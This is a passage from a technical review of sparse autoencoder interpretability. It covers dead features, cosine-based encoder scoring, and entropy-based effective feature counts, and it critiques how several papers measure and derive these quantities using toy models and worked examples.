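Wang and colleagues proposed active subspace initialization, which leaves the data and the loss unchanged but projects the starting encoder and decoder vectors onto the directions with the most variance. This keeps features from starting out pointing where there is little activity. The method suits attention outputs, which vary in many directions. By default it keeps 768 directions, but Evo1's effective rank is only about 3, so one or two directions still dominate. Simon and colleagues got a low death rate on Evo1 only when they kept one or two directions, which made all 8,192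 features start out on a line or in a plane.

### Scoring features by direction

An ordinary encoder gives higher scores to longer activation vectors, even when they match a feature's direction less well. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace this score with

$$s_i = e^{\beta}\,\lVert x_c \rVert^{a} \cos(x_c, e_i) + b_i ,$$

where $x_c$ is the activation vector minus the offset, and training chooses $a$ and the scale $\beta$. With $a = 1$, the score is the usual inner product with a unit encoder vector, apart from the scale. With $a = 0$, the length of the activation vector has no effect.

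Suppose one token has length 100 and a cosine of 0.2 with some feature, and another has length 10 and a cosine of 0.9. With $a = 1$ and no bias, the first scores 20 and the second 9. With $a = 0$, the scores are 0.2 and 0.9. This matters especially for BatchTopK, the selection rule Naihin and Stambler mainly use, because it keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens. Long vectors can fill most of the selected places, and features that respond to short ones may never get a gradient. When they trained a single $a$ for all features, it settled at about 0.26.

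They compared the two scores without AuxK on Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. The SAEs had 16,384 features and trained on 50 million tokens. In the cosine version below, each feature has its own $a$.

| Layer | Dead, ordinary score | Dead, cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

With a single $a$ for all features, 85.3% of features at layer 18 were dead, slightly more than in the ordinary SAE. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the cosine score reduced the share of dead features from 54–69% to 0.1% or less. With AuxK, both kinds of SAE on Qwen3-8B had almost no dead features, so the cosine score may not be needed in practice to keep features alive.

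Naihin and Stambler also found that enlarging a dictionary is an inefficient way to get more live features. Tripling the size of an ordinary dictionary raised the share of dead features from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number of live features grew by a factor of only about 1.4.

### Do the recovered features do useful work?

The best evidence that they do comes from the test of 187 protein concepts on ESM3, which Simon and colleagues also ran on centered SAEs. A concept counted as captured if at least one feature had an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). All the SAEs had 16 active features per input.

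| Slots | Concepts captured, uncentered | Concepts captured, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered SAE with 2,048 slots captured 27 more concepts than the uncentered one with 8,192. But the centered SAE may have had more live features, since a similar uncentered SAE with 64 active features per input had only about 1,400 live ones.

By a rough estimate, the number of live features might explain part or all of the gap. Doubling the centered dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 slots added 21 concepts. If smaller dictionaries gained concepts at the same rate per doubling, going from 1,400 live features to 2,048 would add about 12, less than half of the gap. If only 800 features were alive, which is possible because a smaller $k$ tends to leave more features dead, the shortage of live features would explain the whole gap.

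Centering also changes the features themselves. An uncentered SAE uses some of its 16 activations on every input to reconstruct the mean, which leaves fewer to represent what distinguishes one protein from another. Centering frees these activations and also revives dead features, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributes. One could separate the two effects by deleting random features from the centered SAE until both SAEs had the same number of live features.

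Another result from ESM3 shows that an SAE with more live features doesn't always capture more concepts. When Simon and colleagues normalized each activation vector instead of subtracting the mean, the death rate fell from about 75% to 20%. The SAE then had about three times as many live features but captured fewer concepts than the unnormalized one.

On synthetic data, where the true features are known, the SAE recovered them much better with centering. The recovery score is each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, averaged over the true features. At $\gamma = 40$, it was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. At the tests' default sizes, 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space would score about 0.35, so the uncentered SAE had learned almost nothing about the true directions. This is strong evidence for centering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of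 reviving features either.

Simon and colleagues also computed a monosemanticity score, which uses a separate model to measure how similar a feature's most strongly activating inputs are to each other. In the uncentered SAE on ESM3, about 1,500 of the 8,192 features scored above zero, close to the number of live features. With centering, about 5,000 did. On the vision model DINOv3, almost no features had a meaningful score without centering, but most did with it.

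Some of this improvement comes from counting dead features as zero. On ESM3, centering roughly doubled the number of features with a monosemanticity score above 0.5 but more than tripled the number with any score above zero, so the share of nonzero scores above 0.5 fell by about 40%. Features with nonzero scores were not clearly more monosemantic on average.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs with and without AuxK on the same data to help search medical documents. The inputs were embeddings from a Google Gemini model, each a vector that summarizes a whole text. Without AuxK, SAEs with 9,216 features, 64 of them active on each text, had an average of 2,713 dead features. AuxK reduced this to 38, leaving about 41% more live features. With 128 features active on each text, AuxK reduced the number of dead features from 1,296 to 184.

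Reviving thousands of features did not measurably improve the search results. On the collection used for training, they were about the same with and without AuxK. In ten comparisons on other medical collections, AuxK made no clear difference in seven and lowered the quality of the results in three, with the largest drop from 39.6 to 33.1 on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained each version only three times, and search is only one use of an SAE.

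Dictionaries with the same number of live features can also differ in usefulness. Naihin and Stambler trained larger SAEs on Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features and AuxK, so that at least 99% of features were alive under both scoring rules. Reconstruction was about equally accurate with either rule. They then tested on eight datasets how well the single best feature predicted a label, such as a text's language or sentiment. Average accuracy was 66.7% with the ordinary score and 81.3% with the cosine score.

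Most of the difference came from features that only one of the SAEs had learned. When the researchers used only features that both SAEs shared, the difference shrank to 2 points. The ordinary SAE had 55,789 live features with no match in the other SAE, and 86% of their activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. Naihin and Stambler conclude that these features mainly detect the length of the activation vector. But when a language model judged whether features were interpretable, both SAEs scored about 20%, so the unmatched features may represent something that the eight datasets don't test.

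## How can use be measured from activations?

The simplest measure of a feature's use is whether it ever activates, which is how researchers count dead features. But this doesn't distinguish a feature that activates on every input from one that activates on one token in a million. Finer measures also include how often and how strongly a feature activates.

Suppose a layer has 2 neurons and its SAE has 4 features, each with a decoder column of length 1. Over a sample of 10 inputs, the features activate as follows.

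| Feature | Inputs that activate it | Activation on each | Total activation | Mean over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Firing frequency is the fraction of inputs that activate a feature. A feature's mean activation over all inputs is its frequency $f_i$ times its mean activation $m_i$ on the inputs that activate it. Feature 2 has a frequency of 10% and feature 3 has a frequency of 20%, but feature 2 has three times as much total activation because it is much stronger when it activates.

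Means are hard to compare between SAEs, because the size of an activation depends on how researchers scale the data. Dividing each feature's total by the total for all features removes this common scale and gives the activation share. If $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on input $s$, the share is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \sum_s z_{j,s}} = \frac{f_i\,m_i}{\sum_j f_j\,m_j} .$$

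The four shares are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

Bereska and colleagues considered other ways of combining activations. They rejected summing the squares because outliers would count too much. In the example, the squares add up to 6 for feature 1 and 9 for feature 2, so one strong activation would outweigh six ordinary ones. Using only a feature's largest activation would ignore how often it activates, and counting the inputs that activate it would ignore how strongly they do so.

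### From shares to an effective count

The effective feature count combines the shares into one number:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $H(p)$ is the Shannon entropy of the shares, and a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. In the example,

$$H(p) = 0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 \approx 0.898 ,$$

so $F$ is about 2.45. Dividing by the 2 neurons gives $F/N \approx 1.23$ effective features per neuron. If the three live features had equal shares, $F$ would be 3. If one feature had all the activation, $F$ would be 1.

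Dead features have no effect on $F$, however many there are, because $F$ is a product with one factor, $p_i^{-p_i}$, for each feature, and a dead feature's factor is 1. The factors for the three live features are about 1.36, 1.43 and 1.26.

The Frobenius measure is 4/2 = 2, because all four columns have length 1. A thousand more dead features would raise it to 502. Deleting the one dead column instead lowers it from 2 to 1.5, which is still above 1.23. The rest of the gap comes from uneven use, because a column of length 1 counts as a full feature in the Frobenius measure even if it has only a tenth of the activation.

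### Other ways to weigh rare features

$F$ belongs to a family of measures that ecologists use to count species. Ten species in a forest are less diverse if one of them makes up 99% of the trees, and a Hill number expresses this as an effective number of species. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$$^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} ,$$

where the sum leaves out species with a share of zero. A higher $q$ gives more weight to common species. As *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains, a forest with a Hill number of $u$ is as diverse as one with $u$ equally common species.

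| Order | What it computes | Value in the example | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of live features | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | $F$, the exponential of the entropy | 2.45 | 1.23 |
| 2 | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 2.17 | 1.09 |

The formula is undefined at $q = 1$ but approaches $F$ as $q$ approaches 1. The order-2 number has the same form as the participation ratio, which appeared earlier as a way to count features from column norms.

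The order matters little here, but it can matter a lot in a large dictionary. If one feature has half of all the activation and a million rare features share the other half equally, the order-0 count is 1,000,001, $F$ is 2,000 and the order-2 count is 4.

*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) gives reasons to prefer order 1. Order 1 weights rare and common types in proportion to their shares, and it is the only order that lets diversity within groups be separated from diversity between them in a particular way. These are good properties for a measure of diversity, but they don't show that a network needs 2,000 neurons for these features rather than 4 or a million.

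Hill numbers also satisfy the replication principle, meaning that pooling two collections with identical distributions but no types in common doubles the count. This is awkward for an SAE, because $F$ would double if every learned feature split into two that each took half of its activation, even though nothing in the network had changed.

Bereska and colleagues computed $F$ for a 512-dimensional MLP layer of Pythia-70M, using an SAE with 32,768 features. About 21,000 of these features activated in their sample. They report 5,600 effective features in the text but 10,000 in a figure caption, and they do not explain the difference. Per dimension of the layer, there are 64 features in the SAE, about 41 that activated, and about 11 or 20 effective features.

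Small samples make estimates of $F$ too low because they miss rare features. *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients*, an ecology paper, lists this downward bias for Hill numbers of every order below 2. For example, suppose 1,000 features are equally common and each input activates exactly one, always at the same strength. The true value of $F$ is 1,000, but a sample of 1,000 inputs would give about 560, and a sample of 100,000 would give about 995.

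### Correcting for decoder norms

Rescaling every decoder column by the same factor changes the Frobenius measure but not $F$. But if decoder norms are unconstrained, training can rescale each feature separately, which changes the shares.

Suppose feature 2 in the example had a column of length 2 and half the activation. It would contribute the same vectors to the reconstruction, but its total activation would fall from 3 to 1.5. The shares would become 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12, and $F$ would fall from 2.45 to 2.23. If instead feature 1 had a column of length 0.01 and still contributed the same vectors, its total activation would be 600 and $F$ would be 1.04.

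Multiplying each activation by the decoder norm solves this problem, because $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ is the length of the vector that the feature adds. The corrected share is

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert \sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \lVert d_j \rVert \sum_s z_{j,s}} .$$

In both cases above, the corrected totals are again 6, 3 and 1, and $F$ is 2.45. The correction matters only for SAEs whose decoder norms are not fixed, like those of Templeton and colleagues.

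The correction uses the length of each contribution but ignores its direction. If two features have opposite decoder vectors and activate together at the same strength, they cancel out in the reconstruction, but both still get a share.

### What an L1 penalty does to the shares

Bereska and colleagues justify the shares by arguing that the L1 penalty makes features compete for a limited amount of activation, so a feature's activation shows how much it contributes to the reconstruction. One can check this by finding the activation that minimizes the loss for one feature on one input, with everything else fixed.

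Let $r_i = x - \sum_{j \neq i} z_j d_j$ be the part of the activation vector that the other features leave unexplained. The part of the loss that depends on $z_i$ is

$$\lVert r_i - z_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda z_i .$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $-2\,d_i \cdot r_i + 2 z_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda$. Setting this to zero gives

$$z_i = \frac{d_i \cdot r_i - \lambda/2}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2} ,$$

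or $z_i = 0$ if the result is negative. (If activations could be negative, the same formula would hold for the absolute values $|z_i|$ and $|d_i \cdot r_i|$.) For a single feature with a column of length 1, this is the shrinkage described in the first section.

The paper prints a different condition, which in the same notation is $|z_i| = |d_i \cdot r_i| / \lambda$. The two conditions give very different activations, which the table compares for a column of length 1 and a match of $d_i \cdot r_i = 1$.

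| Penalty $\lambda$ | Activation from the derivation | Activation from the printed equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

As the penalty approaches zero, the activation should approach 1, the value that best reconstructs this part of $x$. In the printed equation, the activation grows without limit instead.

The difference affects the shares. In the printed equation, $1/\lambda$ is a common factor and cancels out of every share. In the correct formula, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every match, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their activation than strong ones.

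For example, suppose two features with unit columns never occur together, are equally common and have true strengths of 1 and 0.2. Without a penalty, their shares are 0.83 and 0.17 and $F$ is 1.57. With $\lambda = 0.2$, their activations are 0.9 and 0.1, so $F$ is 1.38. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the weaker feature never activates and $F$ is 1, even though the network's activity is the same in all three cases.

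The derivation doesn't support the paper's description of the activation as proportional to the feature's marginal contribution to the reconstruction. When the activations are set optimally, slightly raising any active feature's activation would reduce the squared error at the same rate, $\lambda$, so all active features have the same marginal contribution.

The total error a feature removes grows roughly with the square of its activation. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and unit columns, matches of 1 and 2 give activations of 0.95 and 1.95. Removing the first feature while holding the others fixed would raise the squared error by about 1, and removing the second would raise it by about 4. A feature's share is therefore a better measure of how much vector length it adds than of how much error it removes.

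Real SAEs also satisfy the condition only approximately, because the encoder computes all the activations in one pass instead of finding the best set for each input. In the earlier example of a tied SAE with a strength of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the activation is 0.987, while the formula gives 0.962 for the same column.

If the penalty is weighted by decoder norm, as in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the best value of $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ is the dot product of $r_i$ and the unit vector along $d_i$, minus $\lambda/2$. This value doesn't depend on the length of $d_i$, which is another reason to use the corrected shares for such SAEs.

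Bereska and colleagues think their measure could also work with TopK SAEs. TopK avoids the bias against weak features, but it doesn't limit total activation, so features no longer share an activation budget.

### The same formula in vector quantization

Researchers applied this formula to other learned dictionaries before they applied it to SAEs. In vector quantization, a network replaces each vector with the nearest of the $K$ learned code vectors in its codebook. If $p_k$ is the fraction of inputs assigned to code $k$, the codebook perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of these fractions. *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported it for speech recognition models as a sign of how much of the codebook the models used.

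The codebook version of dead features is called codebook collapse, in which most codes are never the nearest to any input. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* with both perplexity and the utilization rate, which is the fraction of codes that at least one input uses. Utilization alone can miss very uneven use. If one of 100 codes takes 90.1% of inputs and the others take 0.1% each, utilization is 100% but perplexity is only 2.2.

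Perplexity can also show that a codebook is too large. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), a codebook of 400 codes had a perplexity of about 139, and codebooks of 800 and 1,200 left more of their codes underused. A codebook of 50 had high utilization, but several concepts shared each code, which made the codes harder to interpret. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) found that resetting inactive codes raised perplexity and reduced reconstruction error.

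However, high perplexity doesn't mean that each code has a clear meaning. *DES-JEPA* (2026), which learns codes for sequences of events, makes this point about its own codebook, where 768 codes had a perplexity of about 500. It also counts a code as dead if the code's running average share falls below a threshold, so a code with an occasional stray assignment can still count as dead. A similar rule for SAEs would also count very rare features as dead, even useful ones.

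### Is F a number of neurons?

In vector quantization, each input uses exactly one code, so $p_k$ is the probability that an input uses code $k$, and Shannon's source coding theorem applies directly. A long sequence of codes takes an average of $H(p)$ units of information per code, the same as if there were $e^{H(p)}$ equally likely codes.

The same theorem does not justify Bereska and colleagues' conclusion that, for SAEs, $F$ is the minimum number of neurons that can encode the features without interference. An SAE usually has several features active at once, their activations are continuous, and a feature's share of total activation is not the probability that a source sends one symbol rather than another. The theorem also does not set a minimum number of neurons, since a single neuron with eight distinguishable levels could carry any of eight messages.

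The example shows that $F$ can overestimate or underestimate the number of neurons needed. $F$ was 2.45, so according to the paper, representing the features with two neurons should cause interference. But the table doesn't show which inputs activated which features. The three live features activated 6, 1 and 2 times, so they could have activated on nine different inputs, never together. In that case, two neurons and a ReLU can represent them without error if their directions are the three arrows at 120° from the first section.

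If the features occurred in every combination and at freely varying strengths, with the same totals, $F$ would still be 2.45. But two neurons would give the same activation vector for different combinations, so no decoder could recover all the strengths. A layer with linear features would need three neurons.

A stricter definition of interference would count any overlap between directions. The three features would then need three neurons however they activate, and the minimum number of neurons would be the number of live features, which is at least $F$. In the paper's example, a network has 1,000 features but only 50 effective ones, because most activate rarely. Under the stricter definition, that network would still need 1,000 neurons to keep its features at right angles.

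$F$ has the same value in all these cases because it depends only on each feature's total. For the same reason, if two features always activate together at equal strength, $F$ counts them separately, even though they add the same combined vector every time and one feature could replace both.

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes features contribute independently, which real features don't. They describe $F$ as a proxy for the complexity of a representation and recommend using it to compare networks, not as a literal count. This interpretation is more cautious and easier to defend than their claim about the minimum number of neurons.

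They also tried to account for features that activate together by using the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, but gave up because they believed its rank could not exceed the number of neurons. That limit holds for pre-activations, which are linear in $x$, but not for activations after a ReLU. For example, with the three arrows at 120° and one feature present at a time, the activations are $(t,0,0)$, $(0,t,0)$ and $(0,0,t)$. If the strength $t$ varies, their covariance matrix has rank 3, although the layer has only two neurons. The approach may be worth trying again.

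Ecologists have a similar problem with species that resemble each other. Van Dam points out that Hill numbers treat all types as completely different, and proposes a correction. For example, three equally common three-letter words with no letters in common have 9 effective letters, and dividing by 3 letters per word gives 3 units. If all three words share one letter, there are only 6.24 effective letters, or 2.08 units. The Hill number for the words is 3 in both cases. A similar correction for SAEs would need a way to break features into shared parts.

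Another approach uses feature directions instead of activations. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) calculates the effective rank of a matrix of feature directions, using the formula that Wang and colleagues applied to attention outputs. It then divides the number of features by this rank, after excluding features that the network has not reliably learned. For the three arrows at 120°, the effective rank is 2 and the result is 1.5 features per axis, however often each feature activates. $F/N$ is 1.23 whatever the arrows' directions.

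Different geometries can also have the same effective rank. It is 2 both for six arrows pointing to the corners of a regular hexagon and for three copies each of two perpendicular arrows. Pertl and colleagues add a second measure based on the average squared cosine between pairs of features, but that average is 0.4 for both arrangements.

### Including the cost of the dictionary

Since $F$ ignores dead features, it can't show how many of the SAE's slots go to waste. Description length does include this cost. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine using an SAE to send activation vectors to someone else. The sender has to transmit the activations for every input, plus the decoder once. The description length is the total number of bits:

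$$\text{DL} = \text{bits for the activations} + \text{bits for the decoder} .$$

If $L_0$ features are active on an input, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the activations for that input take at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because the sender also has to say which of the $D$ features are active. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per activation, this is about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 values directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

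The paper also considers an extreme dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and calculates that it needs 13,993 bits per token. But this figure comes from multiplying $B$ by $\log_2 D$, whereas the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs but less than sending the values directly.

Dead features make this bound slightly higher. If half of the 25,000 features were dead, deleting them would save one bit per active feature, or 65 bits per token. A sender who knows how often each feature activates can save these bits without deleting anything, because it takes no bits to encode that a dead feature is inactive. The dead features then add only the bits needed to send their decoder columns.

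The decoder adds less to the description length per token as the dataset grows. A decoder with 25,000 columns of 768 weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes about 307 million bits. That is 0.3 bits per token over a billion tokens, but about 3,070 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the activations take. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore the decoder because they have large datasets in mind. With enough data, dead features have almost no effect on description length per token.

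Description length can also help decide whether a feature should split. Suppose features A and B each appear on 20% of inputs, always at the same strength, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE could learn one feature for each, or three features that never activate together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The table gives the number of bits needed to specify which features are active, and $F$ computed from the corrected shares.

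| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average active features | Bits per input | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of inputs (independent) | Two features | 0.40 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 4% of inputs (independent) | Three features | 0.36 | 1.51 | 2.75 |
| 18% of inputs | Two features | 0.40 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 18% of inputs | Three features | 0.22 | 0.96 | 1.63 |

Splitting always reduces the average number of active features, so a sparsity penalty favors it in both cases. Description length favors it only when A and B usually occur together. $F$ changes in the same direction as description length here, but it differs between two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activity equally well.

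Like $F$, adding up the bits for each feature separately ignores which features activate together. In the example with 10 inputs, the features' frequencies of 60%, 10% and 20% give a total of 2.16 bits per input. If the features never activate together, there are only four possible outcomes, including no activation, and a sender who knows this needs only 1.57 bits. Description length can include such patterns if the code uses them. For example, Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending a "bird" feature only when an "animal" feature is active.

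They tested description length on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. The number of dead features seemed to start rising at about the same dictionary size as the description length, although the researchers did not test this systematically.

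## Do activation measures track the truth better than weight norms?

To compare the two kinds of measure, Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on toy models and computed both the effective feature count $F$ and the Frobenius measure. $F$ matched the toy models far better. But the Frobenius measure was too low, whereas dead features would make it too high, so this experiment doesn't show that dead features cause the problem.

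### The comparison on 100 toy models

The 100 toy models had the same design as Elhage and colleagues' model with 20 true features of steadily falling importance and 5 neurons. They differed in sparsity, the chance that a feature was absent from an input, which ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%. Bereska and colleagues recorded 10,000 activation vectors from each model and used them to train an SAE with 40 slots, tied weights and an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$.

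Such a model represents about five features (one per neuron) when features are almost always present, and can represent up to 20 (four per neuron) when they are very rare. An accurate measure should therefore rise from about 1 to 4 features per neuron as features become rarer.

The researchers calculated their reference values from the toy models' own weights, using a sum of squares (the Frobenius measure) and an entropy-based count. They then applied one version of each measure to the SAEs.

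| Applied to | Sum of squares | Entropy-based count |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model's weights | Correlation of 0.99 with the reference | Correlation of 0.99 with the reference |
| SAE's weights | Nonlinear, from 0.1 to 0.7 | Not reported |
| SAE's activations | Not reported | Correlation of 0.94 with the reference |

The correlation of 0.94 is encouraging because $F$ ranked the models well even when it was computed without access to the toy weights. In a real network, researchers have only the SAE, not the matrix of true features.

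### Why did the SAE's weights give such low readings?

Multiplying the Frobenius readings by 5, the number of neurons, gives the total squared length of the SAE's 40 columns, which was only 0.5 to 3.5. If the SAE had one column of length 1 for each feature the network represented, the total would have been 5 to 20.

Bereska and colleagues blame the L1 penalty for altering the weights. The penalty does shorten columns, but probably not by this much. In these toy models, a feature's strength when present is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For an isolated feature, the earlier calculation for tied weights gives a best column length of about 0.98 at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the training code averaged the squared error over the 5 neurons instead of summing it, the penalty would be five times as strong relative to the error, but the best length would still be about 0.89. That would reduce a Frobenius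 measure of 4 to about 3.2, not to 0.7.

In a separate toy model, Bal measured the shrinkage in activations by freezing the set of features that an L1-trained SAE had selected on each input and readjusting only their activations to minimize the reconstruction error. The activations rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of the reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, the same procedure left the average activation unchanged. Even if the penalty shortened columns as much as it shrank these activations, to about 80% of their proper length, a Frobenius measure of 4 would fall only to about 2.6.

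The readings are also lower than one would expect from an SAE that reconstructs well. Suppose the network represents five features at right angles and only one is present, with direction $u$ and strength $a$. With tied weights and biases of zero or below, the SAE's reconstruction along $u$ is at most

$$a \sum_i (d_i \cdot u)^2 .$$

The sum has to be at least 1 to reconstruct the full strength. The same is true for the other four directions, and the five sums add up to the total squared length of all the columns, so this total must be at least 5. The Frobenius measure must then be at least 1, but all the reported values are lower. Either the SAEs reconstructed these activation vectors poorly, or they had positive biases, or the calculation differed in some other way.

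A wrong divisor could explain the reported range. The formula divides by the number of neurons, 5, but dividing the expected totals of 5 to 20 by the 40 slots would give 0.125 to 0.5, which is close to that range. This would not explain the nonlinear relationship, and the paper gives no direct sign of such a mistake. Checking this would require only the weights of the trained SAEs.

### Where dead features come in

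Bereska and colleagues explain in a footnote that they measure activations instead of weights because of dead features. Their reasoning is sound, since a dead feature's column raises the Frobenius measure but not $F$.

But their experiment does not show this effect. The SAEs had 40 slots for at most 20 true features, so at least 20 slots had no separate feature to represent. If 20 of these were dead and had columns of length 1, they would have added 4 features per neuron to the Frobenius measure, doubling the highest expected value. With columns of length 0.1, they would have added only 0.04. The paper does not report the number of dead features or the lengths of their columns, so the size of the effect is unknown.

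*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats shrinkage and feature starvation as two separate problems in SAE training. Shrinkage lowers the Frobenius measure and dead columns raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel in a single total, and a reading could even be correct by accident. For example, 40 columns with a squared length of 0.5 each sum to 20, which gives 4 features per neuron. This is correct for a network that represents 20 features, even if half of the columns are dead.

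The footnote also cites the toy-model comparison and a section on small transformers as evidence. According to the footnote, small transformers already require the activation-based approach. However, the section reports only $F$, and the appendix on the same experiment doesn't give a weight-based measure for comparison either.

### What the comparison leaves open

The Frobenius measure sums squared weights, while $F$ takes the entropy of activation shares, so the two differ in both the data they use and the formula they apply. $F$ could have done better because it uses activations, or because entropy depends only on relative sizes. An entropy-based count for the SAE's weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

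Suppose an SAE has 20 columns of length 0.3 and 20 columns of almost no length. The Frobenius measure is 20 × 0.09 / 5 = 0.36, which is within the reported range. But the entropy of the columns' relative lengths and the participation ratio of their norms both give a count of about 20, or 4 for each of the 5 neurons. A weight-based measure can therefore be right even if the L1 penalty has shortened every column, as long as it shortened them equally and the unused columns are very short.

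The two kinds of measure were also likely to agree in the toy models because, within each model, all 20 features occurred equally often and had the same range of strengths. (Importance affects how much an error in a feature adds to the loss, not how often the feature occurs.) Two features with equally long columns therefore contributed about equally to the activation vectors, so their shares were about equal.

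In real data, some features occur far more often than others. Suppose a network represents five features at right angles to each other in 5 neurons. All are equally strong when present, but one occurs 100 times as often as each of the others. If an SAE learns them perfectly and they occur separately, the shares are 0.962 for the common feature and 0.0096 for each of the other four. $F$ is then 1.24, or about 0.25 per neuron. A count based on the network's weights is 5, or 1 per neuron, because each feature has its own dimension. The experiment had no models like this, so it couldn't show which measure is better when feature frequencies don't match column lengths.

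The experiment uses the toy model's own weights as the truth and tests which measure can recover the same ranking from an SAE. It therefore also can't show that activations are closer to the truth than those weights are. A measure based only on how active each feature was would count as wrong wherever it disagreed with the weights, even if the researcher wanted to measure activity.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If the true values were 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a measure gave 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The correlation of 0.94 supports using $F$ to rank networks, but not using it to estimate how many features a layer has.

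### How much does F depend on the SAE's settings?

Bereska and colleagues repeated the toy-model test with penalties from 0.001 to 10, toy models with 8 to 32 inputs, and dictionaries 2 to 32 times as wide as the layer. The correlation stayed high in most settings. It fell when the penalty was 10, when the dictionary was too small for the features or so large that features split, and when the toy models were too small or too large to train reliably.

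The researchers attribute these failures to the toy models or the SAE training rather than to the measure. But in practice $F$ can't be separated from the SAE it comes from. A bad setting can be detected in a toy model because the correlation falls, but a language model has no reference to compare against, so a bad setting would only give a different count.

$F$ itself could also vary with the settings even when the correlation is stable, because each correlation compares toy models measured with the same settings. For example, changing the penalty could double $F$ for every model without changing the correlation.

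They tested the size of $F$ more directly with a network trained on sparse parity. Each input has 12 data bits, 4 for each of three tasks, and 3 more bits that select one task. The correct answer is whether the selected task's 4 bits contain an odd number of ones. The network had 64 hidden neurons, and the SAEs had from 32 to 1,024 slots.

With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or 1, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, $F$ kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes. With a penalty of 10, the SAE suppressed the features entirely. The researchers interpret the growth at 0.01 as feature splitting, in which the SAE breaks one feature of the network into several artificial ones.

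The algebra of tied weights shows one way this could happen. Suppose a true feature has strength $a$, and $n$ identical columns represent it together, all active at once and with zero bias. To reconstruct the feature without shrinkage, each column needs a length of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each then has an activation of $a/\sqrt{n}$, so the total activation is

$$n \cdot \frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,a .$$

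Representing a feature with two columns instead of one raises the L1 penalty by 41%. For a feature of strength 1, the increase is about 0.04 at $\lambda = 0.1$ but only 0.004 at $\lambda = 0.01$, so a weak penalty does little to remove duplicates left over from the random starting weights.

The Frobenius measure handles these duplicates better than $F$ does. If each of five features has two identical columns, $F$ counts 10 features instead of 5. Each column has a squared length of 1/2, so the total squared length is still 5. In a tied SAE, activation-based counting corrects for dead features but not for active duplicates, and the Frobenius measure does the reverse. The Frobenius measure loses its advantage on duplicates under the unit-norm convention, where every extra column adds 1 to the total.

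The plateau is good evidence that $F$ no longer depends on the dictionary's size, but $F$ could still have levelled off at the wrong value. Bereska and colleagues chose sparse parity because its structure limits how many meaningful features there can be, yet they don't compare the plateau with a specific number of known features.

### The same penalty can mean different things

Bereska and colleagues argue that comparisons between networks remain valid if the SAEs have identical settings. But the effect of a penalty also depends on the size of the activation vectors. If every activation vector becomes $c$ times as long, the squared error grows by a factor of $c^2$ and the L1 penalty by only $c$. The loss becomes

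$$c^2 \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 + c\,\lambda \sum_i z_i ,$$

where $x$, $x'$ and $z_i$ have their original sizes. This is equivalent to training on the original vectors with a penalty of $\lambda/c$.

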